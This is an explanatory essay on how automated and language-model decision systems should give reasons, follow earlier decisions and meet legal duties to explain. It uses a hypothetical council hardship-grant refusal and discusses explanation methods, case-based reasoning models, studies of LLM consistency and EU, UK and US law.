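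Reason codes are stock phrases that a deployer selects from a fixed list, such as "savings too high" or "insufficient evidence of expenditure". A code can state a rule if its wording includes the test, as in "savings of £2,000 or more after deducting invoiced essential costs". "Savings too high" only names a topic, so Ms Osei can't tell whether the next applicant with £2,600 will also lose. If software picks the code for the factor with the largest negative contribution, the choice is also somewhat arbitrary. Her two contributions tie in the table, so her code would depend on what other applicants sent that year. She would be told that her evidence was insufficient if most sent invoices, and that her savings were too high if most sent quotes.

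Another method, known as anchors, produces something like a rule. An anchor is a minimal set of facts sufficient for the model's decision, with a figure for how reliably the decision follows. For Ms Osei it might read "applicants with savings of £2,000 or more and only a quote are refused in 97% of cases". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that people need such local rules to see whether a model's grounds conflict with good reasons for deciding the other way, and proves that under certain conditions an anchor gives them enough information to contest the decision. That makes it more useful to Ms Osei than her row of contributions. But the 97% figure describes how the model behaves, and the council has not committed to refusing the other 3% or explained how those cases differ.

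### Reasons borrowed from a simpler model

Babic and Cohen (2023) make the most direct attack on such methods in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*. They target SHAP and a related method, LIME, which fits a simple weighted sum to imitate a complicated model near one case and then reports the weights. Those weights describe the weighted sum, which doesn't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original.

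Suppose a law school admits students by their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Its neural network separates admissions from rejections along a curve, and LIME, an explanation method, approximates that curve with a straight line. The line stays close to the curve only for a short stretch. An applicant with an LSAT score of 175 who relied on a line fitted to the middle of the pool would think a grade average of about 3.0 was enough, but the network requires 3.4.

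Drawing a new line for each applicant fixes this but creates another problem. Babic and Cohen describe two rejected applicants, each given a line that explains that applicant's rejection but would have admitted the other. If the two compare their explanations, they will discover that the school cannot have applied both rules, and in fact it applied neither. This is a small version of the *Shelley* problem, because the school has given each applicant a reason that it does not follow in the other's case.

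Babic and Cohen compare the software to a court clerk. A judge refuses a prisoner parole, and the prisoner asks the clerk why. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had a high school equivalency diploma, and offers this as the reason. If they had all worn blue T-shirts, that would have matched the outcomes equally well. The clerk knows that judges should ignore T-shirts, but the software lacks that knowledge. Even the diploma may have had nothing to do with the decision.

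They prefer models simple enough to state outright, such as a rule that admits everyone whose LSAT score divided by 100, plus grade average divided by 2, exceeds 3.5. Simple models can be less accurate. In their invented data, a straight-line model makes nine mistakes in 150 cases and the neural network makes six. They would not require simple models everywhere, but they tentatively favour banning opaque ones for some decisions that raise concerns about procedural justice. Price (2025), reviewing their article in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, makes a similar distinction and suggests that opaque models would be allowed in many medical systems. A public body's hardship grants seem to be among the decisions where they should be banned, particularly as the council's rule is short enough to print on a postcard.

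The best reply comes from Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), who point out in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that people rely on human experts' explanations, though these are often unfaithful too. An approximate explanation can still help users predict a system's behaviour and catch its errors. They cite a study in which radiologists' accuracy in identifying lung lesions was 4.7 percentage points higher when their AI system highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a related case for using post-hoc explanations in science, provided that researchers acknowledge that the explanations are approximate and test them rigorously.

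This is a good answer for radiologists, who see many outputs and can check them against the X-ray, but Ms Osei sees one output and has nothing to check it against. Hatherley and colleagues themselves describe a manager who blames the budget for rejecting a proposal when the real worry is about the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the manager's answer, just as an invoice might not change the one Ms Osei received.

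A deployer can turn an approximation into a commitment by following the stated rule whenever the model's output conflicts with it. The law school would then have to admit the applicant it had told that a 3.0 would be enough. A deployer that won't accept this should present the rule as an estimate.

Another reply is that the real reason doesn't matter. Babic and Cohen attribute it to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who argues that a bank may explain a refused loan by any legitimate reason consistent with the data, such as a low income or a poor credit score, whether or not the model relied on it. Babic and Cohen responded in 2023 with the example of two pilots, one flying behind the other. If the lead pilot slows down because of cloud but says it was because of the distance between the planes, the pilot behind will misjudge the leader's next move and they may crash.

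In their later paper with Savulescu, Babic and colleagues come somewhat closer to Hadfield's position. They now hold that people are owed a justification for an automated decision, not an explanation. They compare this to an appeal, where the higher court reviews the trial judge's stated reasons, not the judge's motives. They still reject SHAP and LIME, which they think supply neither the real grounds for a decision nor good moral ones, and they doubt that software should produce justifications at all.

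Schauer's argument is a problem for the view that any legitimate reason will do, because each reason commits whoever gives it to something different. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income is low, she has grounds to expect one when her income rises. She would not have those grounds if the bank had cited her credit score. So a justification can be enough only if the deployer follows it in later decisions, which is hard when the model relies on something else.

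### Whose rule it is

Judges take most of the rules they state from statutes and earlier cases, but they also make some themselves. Sherwin observes in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that modern judges openly admit that they create law for future cases when they explain their decisions. Their office allows this, and a higher court or a legislature can usually correct them.

A language model that drafts refusal letters holds no office. Any authority it has to state a rule comes from the deployer, and the deployer's published policy is where to look for its rules. The council's policy does not mention quotes, but a model that has to give a reason may still write "Quotes are not acceptable evidence under this scheme", which looks exactly like policy. If nobody at the council decided this, the model has in effect made a rule for every later applicant.

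The same thing can happen less visibly inside a scoring model. In the *Columbia Law Review* symposium *Common Law for the Age of AI* (2019), Katherine Strandburg compares developing the criteria for an automated decision tool to rulemaking. She warns that people who can't understand the tool find it harder to judge whether its criteria will work for unusual cases. A council using such a tool may have a de facto policy on wheelchair repairs without ever having considered them.

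*A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a more disciplined design. The program explains a result by listing the verified regulations behind it. If no regulation applies, it reports that the situation is outside their scope. If some apply but the case satisfies none of them, it leaves the result undecided and asks the user for information that might be missing. If the matched regulations lead to incompatible results, it reports a contradiction.

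In Ms Osei's case, a system built along these lines could cite the savings limit and the exclusion for committed money, but it would have no rule to cite on whether a quote is enough. It should then pass that question to an officer with the authority to answer it. The council could publish the officer's answer as guidance, which later letters could cite. Ms Osei would wait longer than she would for an instant refusal, but the guidance would spare the next applicant with a quote that delay.

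As a safeguard for letters that a language model drafts, the council could require a reference to a paragraph of the policy for every sentence that states a rule, and send any letter missing a reference to a caseworker. Someone would still have to check a sample, since a model can cite a real paragraph that doesn't support the sentence.

### How much to commit to

Judges have good reasons to be wary of broad rules. Schauer accepts that a court giving a reason partly decides future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, and that broader reasons leave the court less freedom. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that the US Supreme Court should routinely give narrow reasons to limit this effect. Stevens (2020), in *Setting precedents without making norms?*, agrees that judges should state their reasons and work towards general rules, but thinks they may sometimes do this better by not formulating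 the rule yet.

The council could easily regret the rule "a quote is never enough". Suppose the only repairer who will visit a disabled tenant issues invoices only after payment. The tenant needs the savings to pay the repairer, but the council won't leave them out of its calculation until it sees the invoice.

But a narrow reason is still general. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Company* (1916), which held a car maker liable to a driver who had not bought the car directly from it, Judge Cardozo could have written the reason to cover Buicks, cars or manufactured goods. Each version would have covered more than the one car in the case. The council has a similar choice between "a quote for work you have not booked", "a quote", and "anything that does not oblige you to pay". It can also state an exception for suppliers who will not invoice before payment.

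Not every exception is acceptable. Gowder (2016), in *The strong version of the rule of law*, argues that "treat like cases alike" gives no guidance until someone says which differences matter. His test is whether the distinction can be justified by public reasons, meaning reasons one can offer to every citizen as an equal. The test allows reserving front seats on a bus for disabled people but not sending Black passengers to the back. The council could defend the exception for late invoices to any applicant it refused, but not an exception for applicants who write persuasive letters.

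The argument for leaving room also assumes that whoever decides the next case will exercise judgment. A court that decides narrowly leaves the next case to a judge who will think about it. A fixed scoring model applies the same weights to the next thousand applications, so leaving its rule unstated preserves no judgment and only keeps applicants from seeing how they are already being assessed. A language model that reads each file afresh may respond to unusual facts, but if it decides two similar files differently for no reason anyone can state, that is not the flexibility Sunstein had in mind.

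A narrow reason makes most sense in the first case of its kind. The officer who decides Ms Osei's application could reasonably write that a quote for work she has not booked does not commit her money, and leave other kinds of quote to later decisions. After a few dozen such cases, the council should be able to write a general rule with exceptions, and it can change that rule for future applicants if it gives them notice.

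## Following and distinguishing earlier decisions

The council gave Mr Hale a grant when he had £2,400 in savings, so Ms Osei might ask why £2,600 disqualified her. A court facing that question could follow the earlier decision or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it by naming a relevant difference between the two cases. The council could state a good rule in its letter and still treat Ms Osei unfairly if it did not apply that rule to earlier applicants.

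### What binds, and what counts as a difference

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that compares judges with AI models, starts from an old dictionary definition, under which a precedent can be an example or a rule for later cases. Lawyers call the rule the holding, and the facts of the case show how it applies. Precedent matters most when a judge dislikes the earlier decision, since the idea of a system of precedent, as the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah put it, is that judges must sometimes follow decisions they disagree with. Lower courts must follow higher ones, and courts normally follow their own earlier decisions. The highest courts can abandon theirs, as the US Supreme Court did with its abortion precedents in *Dobbs* (2022).

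Only the holding of an opinion is binding. It covers what the court needed to decide on the facts in front of it. Anything else is a dictum, which later courts may find persuasive but can ignore. In the better letter to Ms Osei, the sentence about a quote not obliging her to pay is the holding. "An invoice or a signed order would be enough" is a dictum, because she had sent neither. A court could later go back on a remark like that, but the council shouldn't, because Ms Osei may book the repair relying on it.

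A distinction must rest on a difference that matters, and lawyers disagree about how to define one. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed two limits. A judge who distinguishes a precedent may only narrow its rule by adding a condition, and the narrower rule must still justify the earlier result. Suppose the council adds "provided that a document obliges the applicant to pay" to its rule on committed money. The new rule meets both limits because Mr Hale had an invoice. But adding "provided that the cost is a funeral" would also meet them, though nobody would accept it.

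Rigoni (2014), in *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, describes a stronger objection from Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, who think such limits are illusory because a judge can reword any rule to satisfy them. They see precedents strictly as rules. Rigoni replies that this view ignores distinguishing, which judges do all the time. He prefers theories in which a precedent settles how the reasons on each side weigh against each other, so a judge who distinguishes it has to point to a further reason missing from the earlier case.

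### Factors for each side

Researchers in AI and law have tried since the 1980s to make "relevant difference" precise enough for a computer. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley's program HYPO generated arguments about cases in which a company accuses a competitor of misusing its trade secrets. Its successor, Vincent Aleven's CATO, describes each case by its factors, which are facts that favor one side without settling the case. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (Zhang and Ashley, 2026) lists all 26. The suing company's case is stronger, for example, if the competitor signed a nondisclosure agreement or bribed an employee, and weaker if the company took no security measures or anyone could learn the secret by taking the product apart.

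If the company won the earlier case, the competitor in a new case can distinguish that precedent by naming either a factor that helped the earlier company and is missing now, or a new factor that helps the competitor. Differences that make the new case even stronger for the company don't count. The company can then downplay a distinction by showing that another factor plays the same role. *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation* (Prakken and Ratsma, 2022) gives an example in which the earlier competitor got the secret by deception and the new one by bribery. The company can reply that both are dishonest ways of getting it.

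Three factors are enough for the hardship grants:

- Committed cost (for the applicant): she has set money aside for an essential cost, and without that money her savings are under the limit.
- Savings over the limit (for the council): her total savings are £2,000 or more.
- Commitment unproven (for the council): no document obliges her to pay.

Mr Hale's case had the first two. Ms Osei's has all three.

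### Ranking one reason above another

In 2011, the philosopher John Horty proposed two ways of using factors to test whether a new decision is consistent with earlier ones. In one, the result model, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a new case must come out the same way as a precedent if it has at least all the factors that supported the precedent's outcome and no additional factors against that outcome. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning, because the new case supports the outcome at least as strongly as the precedent did.

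The reason model also takes account of why the precedent came out as it did. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) defines the reason of a case as the winning side's factors that the judge considered sufficient, given all the opposing factors present. If r is that reason and C is the set of opposing factors, the decision establishes a ranking:

r > C

Any set of factors that includes r then also outranks any set drawn from C, because adding support for the winner or removing support for the loser can only strengthen the case for the same result. A later decision breaks with precedent if it reverses one of these rankings.

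| Decision | Stated reason | Opposing factors | Ranking | Consistent with Mr Hale's grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to Mr Hale | Committed cost | Savings over the limit | Committed cost > savings over the limit | – |
| Refusal of Ms Osei | Savings over the limit | Committed cost | Savings over the limit > committed cost | No |
| Refusal of Ms Osei | Commitment unproven | Committed cost | Commitment unproven > committed cost | Yes |

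So the council may refuse Ms Osei because she has no proof, but not because of her savings. The one-line letter, "Your savings exceed the £2,000 limit", reverses the ranking that the council made when it paid Mr Hale. A letter that relies on the missing proof does not, because Mr Hale had an invoice and the council never compared a committed cost with an unproven one in his case. Under the result model, stated reasons don't matter. The council could send either letter, because Ms Osei's case has a factor against her that Mr Hale's lacked.

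The council might object that a quote doesn't commit money, so the first factor was never present and there was nothing to outweigh her savings. Horty's model can't settle that because it takes the factors as given. But the council would then be relying on the quote earlier, when deciding which factors are present, so it would have to mention the quote in an honest letter either way.

A precedent's reach depends on the reason given for the decision. Suppose Mr Hale had also been facing eviction. Later applicants with a funeral bill who were not facing eviction could rely on his grant if his letter cited only the bill, but not if it cited the bill and the eviction together.

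By refusing Ms Osei, the council also ranks a lack of proof above a committed cost. It therefore can't now pay the disabled tenant whose only repairer sends invoices after payment merely because of the committed cost. It can pay because of the committed cost and the repairer's terms together, since no earlier decision has ranked that combination, and so make an exception to the rule without contradicting it.

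### Explaining an output by past cases

Prakken and Ratsma use the result model to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems whose workings they can't see. They treat the system's training data as its precedents. For each output, their method cites the most similar past case with the same outcome, then generates an argument about it. One side distinguishes the case or cites another that went the other way, and the other side downplays the differences. Ms Osei might learn that the system refused an earlier applicant who had only a quote for a boiler, and that the comparison assumes a wheelchair repair is no different, which she could dispute.

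The method shows how someone could justify an output, and Prakken and Ratsma are clear that it doesn't show how the system reached it. Their experiments also suggest that such justifications are easy to find. One dataset described 7,032 customers of a phone company, and a simple statistical model predicted who would cancel. A past case with the same outcome and no relevant difference was available for 97% of the model's correct predictions and 94% of its wrong ones. In a smaller dataset on university admissions, the figures were 95% and 69%, so there the lack of a matching precedent gave some warning of a mistake. On average, 77 past customers or 106 past applicants were equally good precedents, so a deployer could cite whichever looked best.

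Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, measured how often cases in training data are consistent with precedent. They counted a case as consistent if no other case in the data forced the opposite outcome. Only 8% of cases in their main dataset were consistent. The dataset recorded whether 5,873 criminal defendants reoffended within two years. Journalists had published it to investigate COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts.

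Two outliers caused much of the inconsistency. A 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offences had not reoffended, and a 49-year-old woman with none had. If he had not reoffended, then a fortiori neither should anyone who looked less risky on every measure, so his case alone dictated the outcome of 4,036 others. Hers dictated nearly 5,000. Such inconsistency is unsurprising because the data records what people did, and people don't follow precedent when they reoffend. The data became fully consistent when the researchers kept only age and earlier offences and replaced the real outcomes with the verdicts of a simple risk rule. A deployer should therefore take its precedents from decisions, and not from later events such as whether someone fell behind on the rent again.

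Even decisions made by a fixed rule can fail the test. Van Woerkom and colleagues also used an invented benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital had to be nearby for in-patients and far away for out-patients, so a greater distance counted for some pensioners and against others, and at most 71% of the cases were consistent. In a version without the features that caused this problem, 100% were consistent. The council's rule avoids the problem because a committed cost never counts against anyone.

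### Whether language models can tell cases apart

Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested six language models on CATO's factors. Each problem compared a new case with a precedent, with four factors in each, and every task had 253 problems. In the first task, all six models listed the distinctions perfectly. In the second, they had to say whether a lawyer could emphasise a given distinction, downplay it or both, which depends on whether other factors support the same point. The five models that reason before answering scored between 65% and 92%, with GPT-5 the best. In the third and hardest task, the models had to find every significant distinction, meaning one that a lawyer can emphasise and the opponent can't downplay. The same five scored between 11% and 34%. The sixth model, a version of Qwen3 that doesn't reason before answering, scored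 30% on the second task and zero on the third.

These were 2025 models, and current ones would probably do better. The scoring was also strict, because one missed or extra distinction made the whole answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues got their answer key from an ordinary program that applies the definitions exactly. The council could use a similar program to check each draft refusal against its earlier rankings, and wouldn't need a language model for this step.

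The program would still need something to read Ms Osei's application and notice that she sent a quote. Language models seem better suited to this. Zhang and Ashley had models write short passages about trade secrets and label them with CATO's factors, and a human check confirmed the labels on 217 of 220, but real applications are messier than passages written to illustrate a factor. Zhang and Ashley could also detect all 26 factors in the internal activity of three small models, but counting words and word pairs worked almost as well, so this isn't evidence that the models understand the legal ideas.

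A simpler design would give a language model similar past cases and let it decide. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 65 borderline requests for things such as refunds and warranty repairs, under paraphrased public policies. In one, an Airbnb guest wanted money back because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The researchers showed each request beside three near-copies, altered so that the policy clearly called for either refusal or approval. For example, the guests had left the tap running, or they had no hot water for their entire winter stay. The researchers also switched the decisions recorded for those copies.

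With no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 51.5% of the requests. The table gives its approval rates with past cases. The third column shows the result of Horty's a fortiori reasoning, on the assumption that the altered copies are simply weaker or stronger than the request.

| Past cases shown | Recorded decision | What precedent requires | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Approved | Approval | 76.7% |
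| Weaker | Refused | Nothing | 32.1% |
| Stronger | Approved | Nothing | 40.0% |
| Stronger | Refused | Refusal | 6.4% |

The results in the first and last rows look like respect for precedent. In the middle rows, the past cases were distinguishable and should have made no difference, yet approvals fell in both. In one, the past guest who was refused had wasted the hot water, which is no reason to refuse a guest who didn't. The fall in the other seems to be a contrast effect, in which having only ten minutes of hot water looks like a minor complaint compared with having none.

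Larger models behaved differently, though not obviously better. Yao and colleagues found no clear tendency to follow the recorded decisions in Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, which is defensible because the instructions were to apply the written policy. But when the past cases came without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved less often beside strong cases than beside weak ones. On requests where human annotators had agreed on an answer, a search that supplied correctly decided cases lowered Opus's agreement with them by 20 percentage points and Sol's by 15. Giving a model precedents evidently doesn't ensure that it uses them as a judge would. (In simulated appeals, *Judge AI* (2026) found newer models reliable when precedent supported the lower court and more variable when it required a reversal.)

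### What the council's precedents would be

The precedents a system cites have to exist, and a language model can't be relied on to reproduce them from its training. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), the models' answers mentioned precedents 441 times, and 295 of those mentions were false. The council's system should cite only cases from a stored record.

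Caputo compares precedent to training data, since both let the past guide new decisions. The comparison isn't much help to Ms Osei, because a model trained on thousands of old files isn't bound to follow any one of them, and she can't cite one to challenge its decision. Old files also tend to lack reasons, which is why van Woerkom and colleagues could apply only the result model to theirs. A usable record would list each case's factors, its outcome, the reason given in the letter and the date.

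The date of an earlier decision matters more for an AI system than for a court. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) argues that a decision made on the same day or in the same week can't bind a later court, because that court may not yet have the reasons for it. An AI system might decide four hundred applications in a minute, each without access to the other decisions. If the same new question comes up in thirty of them, the council should hold those thirty back until an officer has decided one.

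A language model can also decide the same request differently on different runs. Yao and colleagues wrote 310 requests and had DeepSeek decide each one four times without past cases. In 65 of them, about a fifth, it approved at least once and refused at least once. If Mr Hale's application was that close, his grant may have depended on chance in a single run and not on any ranking of reasons. The council still paid him and gave him its reason, so it should treat the decision as its own. For later cases, it could run each application several times, send any split result to an officer, and add the officer's decision to the record.

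Replacing the model raises a similar problem. The tendency to follow recorded decisions measured 28 percentage points in Claude Haiku 5.5 and was undetectable in Opus 5.5, a larger model from the same family. An update could therefore change how the council treats precedent without anyone intending it. The commitments belong to the council, so they should survive the update. The council can test a new model on the recorded cases before the model decides real ones.

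### Privacy, old mistakes and easy distinctions

Courts mostly sit in public, but benefit files are confidential, and Ms Osei has no right to learn about a death in Mr Hale's family. The council could publish only the factors and the outcome: savings over the limit, committed cost, invoice supplied, granted. This would protect Mr Hale reasonably well, although in a small district an unusual combination of factors may still identify someone. It would also remove details that Ms Osei might have used to argue that her case is like his. A reviewer with access to both full files could make the comparison for her.

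Following earlier decisions can spread their mistakes. Van Woerkom and colleagues prove that adding cases to the record never removes a constraint in the result model, so one mistaken refusal can go on requiring further refusals indefinitely. When Yao and colleagues reversed every decision in a store of past cases, the approval rate of DeepSeek, a language model, shifted by 25 percentage points towards the reversed decisions. In a separate test, a warning that past decisions might be wrong weakened DeepSeek's tendency to follow them but didn't remove it.

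Courts have appeals and overruling for this purpose. As an equivalent, the council needs an officer who can strike a case from the record, publish the reason, and reopen refusals that relied on it. It could also borrow from civil-law systems, where, as Caputo notes, something like precedent can emerge only after a long series of similar decisions. A single stray refusal would then not bind later decisions, but neither would a single grant, so Ms Osei would need to find several grants like Mr Hale's.

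Precedents can also constrain too little. Schauer, whose account of reasons as commitments applies here too, points out that any two cases differ in infinitely many ways. A language model asked to distinguish Mr Hale's case will find grounds in seconds, such as that a funeral can't wait, his bill was smaller, or her wheelchair may still work. Horty's model limits this only if the list of factors is fixed, because anyone who can add a factor can avoid following any precedent. The council should therefore settle its list in advance and let only an officer add to it. Once added, a new factor should count in every later case, even when the council would prefer that it didn't.

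A fixed list still can't guarantee sincerity. Rigoni acknowledges that a judge may cite a new fact without believing that it is a reason, and he doesn't try to account for such cases. If the council had rejected Ms Osei's application because of her postcode, a letter citing the unproven commitment would still pass Horty's test. Detecting this requires evidence from outside the letter, such as how the council treated applicants from other postcodes who also had only a quote.

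## What affected people must be told today

Several laws require organisations to tell people something about automated decisions, and two expressly require the real reasons. But no law requires the council to send Ms Osei everything a judge would put in a judgment.

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" AI system. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive covers automated credit checks, and Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) covers restrictions that online services place on users' posts or accounts. American lenders must send an adverse-action notice when they refuse credit. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in 2025. The table compares these duties with faithfulness and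 with what judges do for the losing party.

| Duty | Answer the person's case | State the rule | Deal with earlier decisions | Give the real reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | No, but the person can contest the decision | Procedure and principles | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | "Main elements" of the decision | No | Not expressly |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | No, but the person can respond and ask for a review | "Logic" of the assessment | No | Not expressly |
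| DSA, Article 17 | No, but the person can complain | Yes, and why the content breaks it | No | In part: the facts relied on |
| US adverse-action notice | No | No, only the main factors | No | Yes |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | No, but the person can respond and contest the decision | Not expressly | No | Not expressly |

None of the six requires a deployer to explain earlier decisions, so Ms Osei could not use any of them to find out why Mr Hale got his grant. None requires the first letter to respond to the person's arguments either. Four let people object afterwards. A judge hears the arguments before writing reasons that respond to them, but a refused applicant has to work out what to argue from the reasons given, so a vague or false reason also weakens the objection.

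### The €10 phone contract

This problem reached the EU's highest court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, even though the assessment had found the opposite, and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

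CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything further, and lost in 2019. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had told CK nothing new since the ruling. CK went to court to have the ruling enforced.

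The Vienna court hearing this second case asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court worried that without a check like this, any company could give out incorrect information, and the right to information would be useless. It referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

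The CJEU ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to let people effectively contest an automated decision, as the GDPR allows, and they can't do that unless they understand the reasons for it. A formula or a description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

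The judges also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog commentary on the case, presents this as a requirement for companies, but the judges left the national court to decide whether such an explanation is enough.

The CJEU considered two possible explanations for the mismatch. If the agency had not given CK the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand that profile as part of her personal data. If the profile and the score she received differed, the agency had to explain the difference and how it had arrived at the result used for the decision. So a deployer can't use one score to decide, show the customer another, and explain only the second.

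This makes faithfulness a legal requirement, at least for decisions that the GDPR covers. Explanations taken from a simpler model that imitates the real one, which Babic and Cohen criticise on other grounds, seem hard to reconcile with that requirement. However, the CJEU did not consider such methods, and it requires explanations to be concise, which leaves some room for simplification.

CK had a right to the real reasons, but no obvious way to check them. The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held instead that a company claiming trade secrecy, or the privacy of other customers, must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian statute generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the CJEU held that no country may decide in advance which interest prevails. An authority that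 has the formula could also compare it with the explanation, although the judgment describes the authority's task only as weighing the competing interests.

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the credit industry a circular warning that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough and that the explanation must concern the individual's own case. The regulator added that it could fine companies that broke the rules. According to the privacy blog datenschutz-notizen, the trade-secret provision was still on the statute book, but Austrian courts and authorities could no longer apply it.

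### Has the AI Act's right to an explanation started?

Article 86 of the AI Act addresses a gap in the GDPR, which arises when a caseworker reads a system's recommendation and then makes the decision, so the machine has not decided alone. The CJEU narrowed this gap in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, which held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 goes further and covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for essential public benefits, so Article 86 would probably cover the decision on Ms Osei's grant if she lived in Vienna. She could ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

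The article applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that it matters only when the GDPR gives a person no such right. Those cases are mostly decisions in which a human takes part. The article's wording is weak for these decisions, because "The system recommended refusal and an officer agreed" accurately describes the system's role without giving the grounds for its recommendation. The courts will have to decide whether the "main elements" include those grounds.

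Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the AI Act through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but it doesn't seem to have moved this date. The amended timetable, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the right under Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe also says, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates.

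However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For uses such as benefits, credit and hiring, those rules start on 2 December 2027. A deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet apply to any. A refused applicant could reply that the legislators expressly postponed other articles but not Article 86. Until a court settles the point, applicants would be wise to rely on the GDPR too where they can.

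### Useful reasons and true ones in credit decisions

The Consumer Credit Directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can get a clear explanation of a credit check that is even partly automated, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance for the decision.

The directive does not define "logic". *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) argues that the explanation must include a justification. Telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to a rejection might help a developer, but it gives the applicant little idea what to do next. When Górski and colleagues showed lawyers the output of common explanation software, the lawyers were unsure how to interpret it because they were used to facts, arguments and evidence. Averages can also mislead. A model might give income half the weight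 across all applicants, even though credit history decided this applicant's case.

Górski draws the same distinction between discovery and justification as Wasserstrom. A judge isn't expected to report which neurons fired, but a judge who relies on an expert can't simply record that the expert gave an opinion. Likewise, a bank that relies on a credit agency's score should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument connecting them. Górski finds support in the directive's wording, which calls for the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic.

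This would give consumers more useful letters. But Górski asks for a "convincing" account, and an account can convince people without being faithful. The paper suggests that a language model could write the justification from the case data and the output of explanation software, supported by expert-written rules. A letter written this way can be at most as faithful as the record behind it. Górski doesn't discuss *Dun & Bradstreet*, which supplies the missing requirement of faithfulness. Since the directive and the GDPR both refer to the "logic" of the processing, and Górski treats the GDPR as a guide to the directive, a court could require a justification built from the procedure the lender actually applied. A lender that could not defend its model's workings to the customer would then have to change the model.

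In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. According to the official commentary, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if its connection with creditworthiness will puzzle the applicant. It also can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

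However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. A notice of this kind for Ms Osei might list "savings" and "evidence of expenditure", which would be true, but she wouldn't learn from it that she should get an invoice.

The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Like the reason codes discussed earlier, the two methods can produce different lists for the same person and the same model. A lender with an express duty to give the real reasons therefore still has to choose which of several real factors to call the main one.

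### What the council owes Ms Osei

Since February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have governed significant decisions taken without "meaningful human involvement". The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced these articles, which let organisations automate such decisions more freely than before. But organisations must give people information about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request, and let them contest the result.

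If the council's system refused Ms Osei without an officer's involvement, she would have all these rights, but "information about the decision" is a vague phrase, and the one-line letter contains some information. She could also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, because the UK kept the GDPR provision that CK relied on. British courts may consider the CJEU's reading, but they don't have to follow it.

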